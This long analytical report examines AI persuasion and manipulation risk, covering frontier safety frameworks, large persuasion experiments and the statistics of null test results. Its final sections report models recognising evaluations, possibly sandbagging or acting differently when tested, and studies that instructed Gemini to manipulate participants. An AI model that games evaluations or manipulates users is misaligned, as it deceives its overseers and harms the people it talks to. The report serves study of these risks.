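Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation as a risk area in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), released on 22 September. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described the addition as putting the company's earlier research on manipulation into practice. Axios noted in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* that OpenAI had removed its own category that year. In the same article, a DeepMind representative said the company would "continue to track this capability" and had built new tests with human participants.

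DeepMind distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*).

To reach the threshold, "harmful manipulation level 1", a model must be able to change people's beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" over the course of their interactions with it, in high-stakes contexts that DeepMind has identified. It must also be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale as a result. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the threshold even if a rival's chatbot is just as manipulative. DeepMind doesn't put a figure on severe harm.

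DeepMind's threshold also seems narrower than OpenAI's old category because it concerns people who interact with the model, while OpenAI's 2023 scale covered articles as well as conversations. A campaign that filled social media with generated posts might not count under DeepMind's definition, however many people read them.

DeepMind labels the manipulation threshold exploratory, saying that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage and that it may change the threshold substantially. The threshold is still subject to the rest of the procedure. In version 3.0, DeepMind used the same criteria for deciding whether a risk was acceptable for manipulation as for weapons and cyberattacks. It gave no such criteria for misalignment, another exploratory area, which it called illustrative.

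If a model crosses the alert threshold for manipulation, DeepMind assesses how close it is to the full threshold and prepares a response. If the model reaches the full threshold, DeepMind develops safeguards such as additional training, monitoring and account moderation, and tests how well they work. It then writes a safety case, a checkable argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which an internal governance body must approve before a general release. DeepMind doesn't require this for internal use or further development. In judging acceptable risk, it may also consider what other public models can do, so a rival's model can make release easier to justify, though it doesn't affect whether DeepMind's model reaches the threshold.

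When a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind also recommends a level of security for its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run without safeguards. Version 3.0 recommended level 2 for manipulation, on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, raised this to "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. DeepMind argued against stronger protection, saying that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that society has some defences against it.

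OpenAI and Meta consider whether a harm is sudden or irremediable when deciding which risk categories to list. DeepMind uses a similar consideration to decide how heavily to protect against a risk already on its list. DeepMind's approach seems better, because a slow harm leaves more time to respond only if somebody is watching for it.

DeepMind kept the definition of the threshold unchanged in version 3.1, which was still the newest edition on 23 September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. The company introduced "tracked capability levels" (unrelated to OpenAI's tracked categories), which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. It set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for a model's ability to evade oversight, but none for manipulation, though it says it may add more. For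 now, a model that caused a lot of moderate harm by manipulating people would not cross any threshold in the framework.

### Replies to the early-warning argument

One objection to this argument is that almost any risk could grow, so a developer that took the argument literally would have to track almost every risk. OpenAI's 2023 framework partly did this with a heading for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified. Mowshowitz regretted that OpenAI dropped the heading in 2025, because OpenAI would now revise the framework only after somebody had identified a danger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the change and argues that the heading had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

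The reply limits which categories a developer should add, but it's a less convincing reason to drop persuasion, which already had written risk levels, tests and published ratings. The early-warning argument singles out a risk only if there is also a plausible route to severe harm and some sign that models are improving. People dispute the route for persuasion, but the February 2025 scores were at least a weak sign of improvement. Mowshowitz's acceptance of the nuclear downgrade shows that someone can hold this view and still set priorities.

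Another, stronger reply to the early-warning argument is that a threshold nobody can measure gives false comfort, because a faulty test can show low risk even when the risk is high. OpenAI's High level for persuasion was so vague that its Medium ratings were hard to interpret. Removing a test like that loses less early warning than the argument implies.

But a developer can learn something from comparisons even when it doesn't know exactly where the danger begins. DeepMind compares each model with earlier models and with a non-AI control, in which people read arguments on flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures, but DeepMind reported that the results were not near its alert thresholds. A later model that did much better on the same test would be a warning even if nobody agreed on the definition of severe harm. However, King writes that success at manipulation in one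 subject area doesn't predict success in another, and that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. A small real difference can also fail to reach statistical significance.

The remaining reply is that an exploratory category commits a developer to very little. DeepMind can move an alert threshold that a model has crossed if it considers the model still far from the full threshold and the risk acceptable. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI team member writing in a personal capacity welcomed the earlier warning levels but found the governance section thin. In that section, DeepMind doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree, and it makes few specific commitments about outside experts.

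These are real weaknesses, but most of them apply to the established categories too. Mowshowitz makes much the same complaint about OpenAI's tracked categories. An exploratory area can also become firmer. Between versions 3.0 and 3.1, DeepMind turned misalignment from an illustration without acceptance criteria into part of a formal risk area with a review process. In the same revision, it dropped the higher of the two misalignment levels, which described a model that could undermine human control even when people were monitoring its reasoning. The change log doesn't mention this. The same could happen to manipulation, and outsiders would notice only by comparing the two editions.

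### Whether lighter tracking would satisfy both sides

Between full tracking and removal there are several possible arrangements, and they differ a good deal in what they oblige a developer to do.

| Status | Written threshold | Tests before release | Published results | If a model crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tracked category | Yes | Every covered model | Promised for major releases | Safeguards before release |
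| DeepMind, harmful manipulation | Yes, exploratory | Each new frontier model, and later versions after a material change | In safety reports | Safeguards and an approved safety case before a general release |
| OpenAI, research category | No | Not required | Summaries "where feasible" | "Potential" responses only |
| OpenAI, persuasion under the April 2025 framework | No | Not required | Not promised | No threshold to cross |

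Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to keep persuasion as at least a research category, and reported that OpenAI's o3 model recommended the same when he asked it. That would have been a fairly small improvement on removal, because neither OpenAI nor anyone else would be sure of getting a comparable series of results. Mowshowitz also argued that OpenAI should at least define High and Critical levels for its research categories, make a qualitative judgement where it can't measure, and treat a model it suspects is High as High.

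DeepMind's arrangement is closer to what both sides need. It preserves the record, the skills and, through the company's safety reports, some public reporting. It requires a human study for each new frontier model, but expensive safeguards only if the results are alarming. DeepMind also has a rule much like the one Mowshowitz asked for. The company says that if it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it designates the model as having reached it and applies safeguards.

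People who want a short list would still have some reason to object, since manipulation takes up a place on it and some of the staff's time. Radsch's concern would also remain. The Gemini 3 Pro study recruited people in the UK through an online platform, so its results are weak evidence about children or citizens of an authoritarian state. DeepMind would have to test such groups directly, which would make the category more expensive and, for some of them, raise harder ethical questions than the original study did.

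Someone who thinks AI persuasion could never cause severe harm has no reason to accept lighter tracking, because they would see even a quick test as wasted effort, however precise its threshold. Lighter tracking is a much better answer to people who dropped the category because the tests were poor, since they would have a reason to develop better ones.

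## What experiments and field data show about AI persuasion

OpenAI didn't give low risk as its reason for dropping the persuasion category, but someone defending the decision could. In April 2025, low risk would have been a reasonable but poorly tested guess. AI had sometimes, but not always, matched human writers at changing opinions, and nobody had shown it changing the outcome of an election. Since then, large experiments have found that chatbots are more persuasive than skilled humans in text conversations. The effects shrink a lot over the following months, and there is still little evidence of AI persuasion doing large-scale damage outside experiments.

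### What OpenAI's tests measured

Before OpenAI removed the persuasion category, it measured things that might lead to harm, but none of its tests directly measured the effect on real victims or voters.

| Test | What OpenAI measured | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's articles and chatbots against professional writers | Change in people's opinions on political topics | Whether anyone voted or acted differently |
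| Replies to posts on the ChangeMyView forum | Raters' view of how persuasive each reply was | Whether a reply changed anyone's mind |
| MakeMePay | Whether another model handed over imaginary money | How a person would respond to the same con |
| MakeMeSay | Whether another model said a codeword | Any effect on a person's beliefs |

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticised OpenAI in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* for judging how persuasive its o1 model was mainly by raters' impressions. People's ratings of how persuasive a message is rarely match its effect on opinion, so the scores could have been far too high or far too low. OpenAI had measured real opinion change for GPT-4o a few months earlier, so the o1 tests were a step back in this respect.

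Researchers can't ethically inflict severe harm on participants, so they can't measure it directly in experiments. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own work at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. At best, researchers can measure whether real people change their beliefs or behaviour, and then argue about what that would mean on a large scale.

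### The evidence in April 2025

Most early studies tested single messages. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) summarises several trials with American and British voters. Messages by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, increased US voters' support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by about 2 to 4%. Comparisons with human-written messages gave mixed results.

Conversations seemed to have stronger effects. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), American voters explained why they leaned towards Joe Biden or Donald Trump, then discussed the two candidates with an AI over five exchanges. The voters as a group moved towards Biden, although nobody had told the models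 to argue for him. Few of these studies compared the chatbot with a human persuader, so most couldn't show whether AI added much to what campaigns already do.

Chen and colleagues at Yale compared chatbots with persuasive material made by people. In their first experiment, 5,198 people either chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy, or watched an unrelated video. The researchers chose the teacher's video because it had worked unusually well in earlier research. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points and the teacher's video by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. A second experiment compared a newer Claude model with ordinary 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three political issues, and the chatbot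 again did no better.

The Yale team also estimated what a campaign would spend to get people's attention. With that included, they estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. But traditional methods were much easier to scale, so the team concluded that chatbots probably didn't yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies.

This paper is the best evidence that the risk to elections was low when OpenAI removed the persuasion category. It is dated 2 May 2025, 17 days after the removal, and provides little evidence about fraud. Chen and colleagues also expected the risk to grow as models improved and as it became easier to get people talking to chatbots, so anyone who accepts their whole conclusion has a good reason to keep measuring the risk.

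### Conversations with persuasive models

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), was already under way when OpenAI made its decision. It collected data from 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant talked to one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average, while the model tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers then compared participants' agreement with the position, on a scale from 0 to 100, with that of a control group. Kobi Hackenburg, who works at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, led two later studies described below.

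The August 2024 version of GPT-4o raised agreement by 8.6 points, and the version of 27 March 2025 raised it by 11.8. The researchers believed the two versions were about the same size and attributed the gain to post-training, the training a developer does after a model has learned from its main body of text. The update made the model over a third more persuasive and was dated 19 days before OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, so testing only the 2024 version would have missed the increase.

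Making models bigger mattered less. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in the main training run would add about 1.6 points. Telling a model to fill its arguments with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Personalising the conversation never added more than one point. This suggests that the lack of personalisation in OpenAI's tests mattered less than the company had feared, at least for political conversations.

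The team also found that a small model could catch up with a much larger one. They used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which Meta lets anyone download, to generate at least a dozen possible replies at each turn. A second model then chose the reply most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. The finding slightly supports removing the category, because tracking persuasion at OpenAI doesn't stop a propagandist from using another developer's model. But a developer that has stopped measuring persuasion can't tell how much its own model adds to what is freely available.

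Greater persuasiveness also came with lower accuracy. When the researchers combined the most effective model, prompt and training method, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the factual claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

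Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested similar conversations during real election campaigns in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the shifts among voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate were around 10 points. The American effects were larger than those of typical television advertisements but smaller than the Canadian and Polish ones, probably because American voters had firm opinions about both candidates. This is a reason to doubt that effects measured on obscure policy questions would carry over to a presidential race.

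### Contests with expert humans

The Yale experiments left open whether a chatbot could persuade people better than a human could in the same kind of conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants were randomly matched with an AI model or a human persuader and didn't know which they had. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. The human persuaders also included canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

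| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them. They could see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching did not close the gap, and when the researchers estimated each persuader's effect separately, no individual exceeded the AI's average.

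The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and as briefly as the debaters. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Persuasion rose with the number of claims, whether or not they were true. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied.

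AI can put far more material in front of someone in the same few minutes, so these results don't show that it is better at reading people or choosing words. That advantage might shrink in speech, where nobody can absorb 300 words in an instant, or where human campaigners can paste in prepared answers, which the researchers prevented so that nobody could use AI text. The canvassers were also typing to strangers, which is probably not how most of them learned to canvass. But people usually talk to chatbots in text, and a campaign that uses one has no reason to slow it down.

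### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion matters less if people don't act on it. In the last part of the expert study, canvassers from the same firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had been raising money for the charity for seven years. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. On average, participants gave 7p more after talking to a canvasser, and 21p more after talking to the AI, than after a conversation about something else.

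*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults in all, in which models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and submitted the form. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

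Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, how much a combination changed opinions was essentially unrelated to how many more signatures it got. The fact-heavy approach that worked well on opinions was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. The opinion effects came mostly from people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A developer that measured only opinions could therefore pass a model that was very good at getting sympathisers to act, which is what many campaigns want.

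Google DeepMind's larger study, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, bears on the difference between persuasion and manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants for their views on a public policy, a choice between two investments or a choice between two dietary supplements. Some participants then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of pushing them one way, while others read flip cards that favoured one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in one version and not to deceive anyone in the other. The table gives the share of people who began on the opposite side and switched, calculated from the study's figures.

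| Subject | Flip cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investments, the model changed about as many minds without instructions to manipulate as with them, even though manipulative tactics appeared in 30% of its policy replies with those instructions and 9% without. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. The instructions made a clear difference only on supplements. This complicates the use of a category as narrow as harmful manipulation, because a model that argues one-sidedly but with few manipulative tactics could change opinions just as much.

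The effects on behaviour were weaker. In the investment studies, 62% of people who had talked to the manipulative version put some of a small bonus into their chosen fund, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. In the policy studies, donations didn't differ significantly. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures, which supports Courtney Radsch's objection that context matters.

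### How long the effects last

All these effects fade, but the measured rates differ considerably. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the Yale study, more than half remained after five weeks. The expert study had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, the researchers went back to 2,782 of the people who had discussed political issues, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers gave people in the charity experiment another £1 four and a half months later, neither the AI's earlier appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

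These numbers are fairly reassuring about the risk of AI slowly reshaping a society's beliefs, at least for a single conversation. They are less reassuring about elections, because a campaign can wait until the last week to persuade voters, and they hardly matter for scams, because a victim only has to stay convinced until the payment goes through.

### Why elections have shown so little

Evidence from 2024, the first big election year after ChatGPT's release, suggests that chatbots' persuasiveness did not have a visible effect on elections. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, reviewed cases that *WIRED* had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them and judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers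 rated during that year's major elections.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) had predicted something like this in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They argued that false content was already cheap to produce and plentiful, but that most people saw very little of it, and a small group who sought it out consumed the bulk of it. On this view, demand and distribution limit the spread of misinformation, so a tool that produces more of it, or a better version, changes little.

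The election counts cover public material that journalists and fact-checkers noticed, mostly fake images, audio and video, so they wouldn't include a private conversation between a voter and a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues write in the expert study that political campaigns now reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, but this doesn't show that the conversations persuade them. The 2024 figures are therefore good evidence about deepfakes but much weaker evidence about persuasive conversation, especially with the models of 2026.

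The experiments and the election evidence can be compatible. Chen and colleagues borrow a distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. Experimenters recruit and pay people to receive the message, then measure whether they accept it. A campaign has to achieve both. Suppose it sends a million people a link to a chatbot, and one in a hundred has a full conversation. If the chatbot raises support among those people by 13 percentage points, as it did for the tuition policy in the Yale study, the campaign gains 1,300 supporters. Across the whole million, support rises by 0.13 points, which could decide only an extremely close election.

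The answer depends heavily on whether one in a hundred is the right figure, which nobody knows. In the 2025 study, participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they went on for seven on average. So people may find these conversations more engaging than sceptics expect, although these participants had already agreed to take part in a survey. In all three papers, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that such conversations would be easy to reproduce outside a survey.

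The Yale team's chatbot was as persuasive when it identified itself as an AI as when it claimed to be human. The team found no sign that the public will learn to discount arguments from machines, as some people hope. The result is also discouraging for the idea, which OpenAI supports through C2PA, that tracing the origin of content will help counter AI persuasion. Labels may help people judge whether a video is real, but they seem to do little to make a good argument less persuasive.

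### Where the limit on reach is weakest

The argument about distribution works much better for an outsider who has to buy or win people's attention than for whoever controls a chatbot that people already use. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. A developer that wanted to favour one side, or an intruder who had tampered with its model, wouldn't need to send anyone a link. With so many users, somebody would probably notice a crude attempt, but a slight lean in how the model presents the facts would be harder to prove.

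The argument is also weak for fraud, because a scammer could make a large profit if one person in a hundred replied, even if the message had little effect on the average person. The donation experiment shows that AI can be better than professionals at persuading people to give money, though donating part of a £1 bonus to charity is very different from handing over one's savings.

None of these experiments followed people who talk to the same chatbot for months, as many users now do, so the gap that OpenAI admitted in its o1 card remains. The effect of a single conversation mostly wears off, but further conversations might renew or strengthen it. Hackenburg and colleagues include repeated conversations in their list of what researchers still need to test.

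## What a weak test result can and cannot rule out

Some of the reassuring evidence about AI persuasion comes from studies in which researchers looked for an effect and didn't find one. How strongly such a result supports dropping the risk category depends on how large an effect the researchers could have missed, which a reader can often work out from the size of the study.

### Finding no effect and showing that an effect is small

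Suppose researchers randomly assign 500 people to talk to a chatbot that argues for a policy and another 500 to chat about something else. Everyone then rates the policy from 0 to 100, and the researchers compare the two groups' average ratings. The averages would differ slightly even if the chatbot had no effect, because the groups contain different people.

A confidence interval shows the uncertainty in a measured difference between two groups. It is a range around that difference, calculated so that if researchers repeated the study many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true effect. The range is narrower when the study has more people and when their answers vary less, which statisticians measure with the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 25 points and each group has 500 people, the standard error (the typical amount by which chance shifts the difference) is 25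 × √(2/500), or about 1.6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far on each side, or about 3 points.

If the two groups have the same result, the interval runs from about −3 to +3 points. The researchers will report no statistically significant effect, meaning that the interval includes zero. But their data are also compatible with a 3-point shift, which is not much smaller than the 3.9 points by which a chatbot moved likely Trump voters towards Harris in 2024.

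Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The table shows the power of one imaginary experiment with different numbers of people.

| People per group | 95% interval, points either way | Chance of detecting a true 3-point effect | Chance of detecting a true 1-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 14% | 6% |
| 500 | 3.1 | Just under 50% | 10% |
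| 2,000 | 1.5 | 97% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | Over 99% | 81% |

With 500 people per group, the researchers would miss a real 3-point effect about half the time. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many people. Google DeepMind recruited 610 people for its manipulation study of Gemini 3 Pro. Even with only two groups, the interval on these assumptions would be about 4 points either way. DeepMind found no significant improvement over the previous model, but it could have missed a modest one.

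Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, points out that the usual significance test can provide evidence against the idea of no effect, but not for it. Researchers often forget this. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, cites a finding that about 38% of articles with non-significant results in one psychology journal accepted that there was no effect.

Lakens recommends equivalence testing, which puts the burden of proof on the claim that an effect is too small to matter. Researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter in either direction, then test whether the data can reject effects at least that large. To do this, they check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside those limits. They use 90% because the method combines two tests, one for each direction, each with a 5% error rate.

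In the example with 500 people per group, the 90% interval extends about 2.6 points either side of the measured difference. A measured difference of zero would therefore just rule out a 3-point shift by this standard, but a difference of half a point would not. By Lakens's formula, if a chatbot has no effect, a study needs about 1,200 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is smaller than 3 points, and about 10,700 per group for the same chance of showing that it is smaller than 1 point.

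Some fields conclude that a difference is negligible only when the data rule out a larger one. According to Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, researchers treat two versions of a drug as equivalent only if the 90% interval for the ratio between them falls within 0.80 to 1.25. A few decisions about AI follow similar logic. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

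The hard part is choosing the smallest effect that matters. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a case from medicine, where researchers treat 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale as the smallest meaningful difference because patients with back pain start to say they feel slightly better at that point. Persuasion has no comparable number. Where theory and practice offer no limit, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that researchers can reliably detect with the resources they have. That may be reasonable in psychology, but it would be a bad rule for a company testing its own product, which could treat a larger effect as negligible simply by running a smaller study. With 100 people per group, the limit would be about 0.41 standard deviations, or 10 points in the example.

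### Small shifts among many voters

A weak test result is much less reassuring for elections, because a tiny effect can decide a very close race. If a chatbot raises a candidate's vote share from 50% to 50.1% among 10 million voters exposed to it, the candidate gains 10,000 votes.

In a near-even race, individual votes have a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points, roughly the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome. A study would need about 1.9 million people per group for a 95% interval of ±0.1 points, and it would still have only about a 50% chance of detecting a true change of 0.1 points. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3.9 million per group. The 2025 study of 19 models, which was large for this field, had about 77,000 participants in total.

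Researchers can avoid part of the difficulty by measuring the effect of one conversation, which takes only a few thousand participants. They can then multiply that effect by the number of people likely to have such a conversation and by the fraction of the effect likely to last until polling day. But the estimate is only as reliable as the least reliable of the three numbers, which for persuasion is still the number of people a campaign could reach.

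### When nothing goes wrong in testing

Some harms are easier to count because they either happen or don't. For example, testers can hold many conversations with a model and record how often it gives instructions for making a poison. If it never does, they can't conclude that the rate is zero, but they can calculate how high it might be.

Let p be the chance that the model gives the instructions in any one conversation. The chance that it never gives them in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want the largest p for which the model would still never give them at least 5% of the time, so they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

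If testers see no failures in 1,000 conversations, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.3%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test with hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. A failure rate of 0.3% would produce three million failures in a billion queries.

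*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for trials in which nobody suffered a suspected side effect. It also advises researchers to check how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects, how many patients they included and how long they followed them. The length of follow-up matters for AI too, since a thousand harmless ten-minute conversations provide almost no information about what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for a year.

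The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and AI deployments rarely satisfy either condition. Testers often write many versions of the same request. If 1,000 test prompts are rewordings of 50 scenarios, and the model responds the same way to every rewording, the testers have only about 50 trials, which raises the upper limit from 0.3% to about 6%. Real users who get a refusal can also rephrase the request until something works, then post the successful wording online for thousands of others to copy. Since every user talks to a copy of the same model, one weakness can cause failures everywhere.

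Jones and colleagues developed a way to get more information from a test that finds no harmful output. They estimated the probability that each query would produce harmful output, instead of recording only whether it did. A query that produces nothing harmful on the first attempt might do so once in a thousand attempts. They then extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries in a test set to predict how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

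That improves on counting failures, but a factor of ten is a wide margin, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers. The method also assumes that the test queries are of the same kind as those in real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that if real users sometimes make a rare kind of request that the test set lacks, and the model's behaviour on common requests gives little information about how it handles the rare kind, no forecast based on the common requests will be reliable.

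### What the testers failed to bring out

The errors described so far come from testing too few people or too few queries. A weak result can also come from a test that didn't bring out what the model could do, and adding participants doesn't fix that.

OpenAI treats its test scores as lower bounds because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, which is a good reason not to treat one low score as final. It promises to watch for new techniques and reassess its evaluations when needed. But this promise is part of a procedure for tracked categories, so dropping a category from the list also ends its reassessment.

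The UK AI Security Institute's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much testing effort affects scores on seven sets of difficult tasks, in subjects including software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. It gave up to 12 models between ten and a thousand times more text to work with than testers usually allow, summarised earlier work when it became too long, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. Scores on several of the sets, including the cybersecurity tasks, kept rising well beyond the usual limits. Newer models usually scored higher at the large limits, so a test with a fixed low limit may understate progress more with each generation.

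The gain varied a lot between sets of tasks, and in some conditions the researchers told the model whether its answer was correct, which a real user can't always do. None of the tasks involved persuasion, but persuasion tests can also underestimate what a model can do. Testers who used only the small Llama model's first reply would have missed about a third of the effect it reached when a second model picked its best replies.

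Published research can also understate what AI can do because researchers often test old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. On an index of general capability, the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best model publicly available at the time. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the lag was growing by about four points a year. *Frontier Lag* also estimated that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

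Most papers don't give the dates of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was about a third as large. Gringras and Salahshoor also stress that testing a model behind the frontier doesn't make a paper's findings wrong. Still, anyone who cites a three-year-old null result as evidence about current models should at least check which model the researchers used.

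### Models that recognise a test

Even with plenty of computing power and the latest model, a test can give a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues list this as one reason testing before release has become harder, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell a test from ordinary use. Each model classified 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

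A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily change its behaviour. Li and colleagues asked models directly whether they were being tested, so they measured the ability to recognise a test, not how often models consider the question unprompted. But they cite some evidence that recognition matters, from experiments in which safety-relevant behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals associated with awareness of a test.

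A model may recognise a test without saying so, so Li and colleagues describe spoken awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model remarked so often that it was being tested.

A test result could understate or overstate the risk. A model might behave well because it expects somebody to be checking, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. On tests of ability, it might sandbag, or deliberately do poorly. OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes this problem or else assume a conservative upper limit on what the model can do. Assuming a limit makes sense only if the developer has some idea of what it is, which could be hard to estimate after a weak result from a model that may be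 holding back.

Nobody in the persuasion studies seems to have checked whether the models were holding back. A model could probably recognise that it was in an experiment when asked to argue one side of an assigned policy question for a few minutes. The models in the large studies still persuaded people, so if they were holding back, their true effects would be larger than those measured.

### Harms spread across a society

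Statistical methods work best when researchers can give something to one group and withhold it from another. This is much harder with diffuse harms. For example, chatbots might gradually make people less willing to trust news, courts or each other.

Researchers would need a comparable population that chatbots haven't affected. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots, so many countries may no longer have such a population. People who avoid chatbots differ from users in other ways, and they still read articles, talk to friends and vote in elections that chatbots may have influenced. The harm could also take years to appear, by which time the models, the news media and the economy would all have changed. If trust fell, researchers would struggle to separate the effect of chatbots from that of a recession, a scandal or social media.

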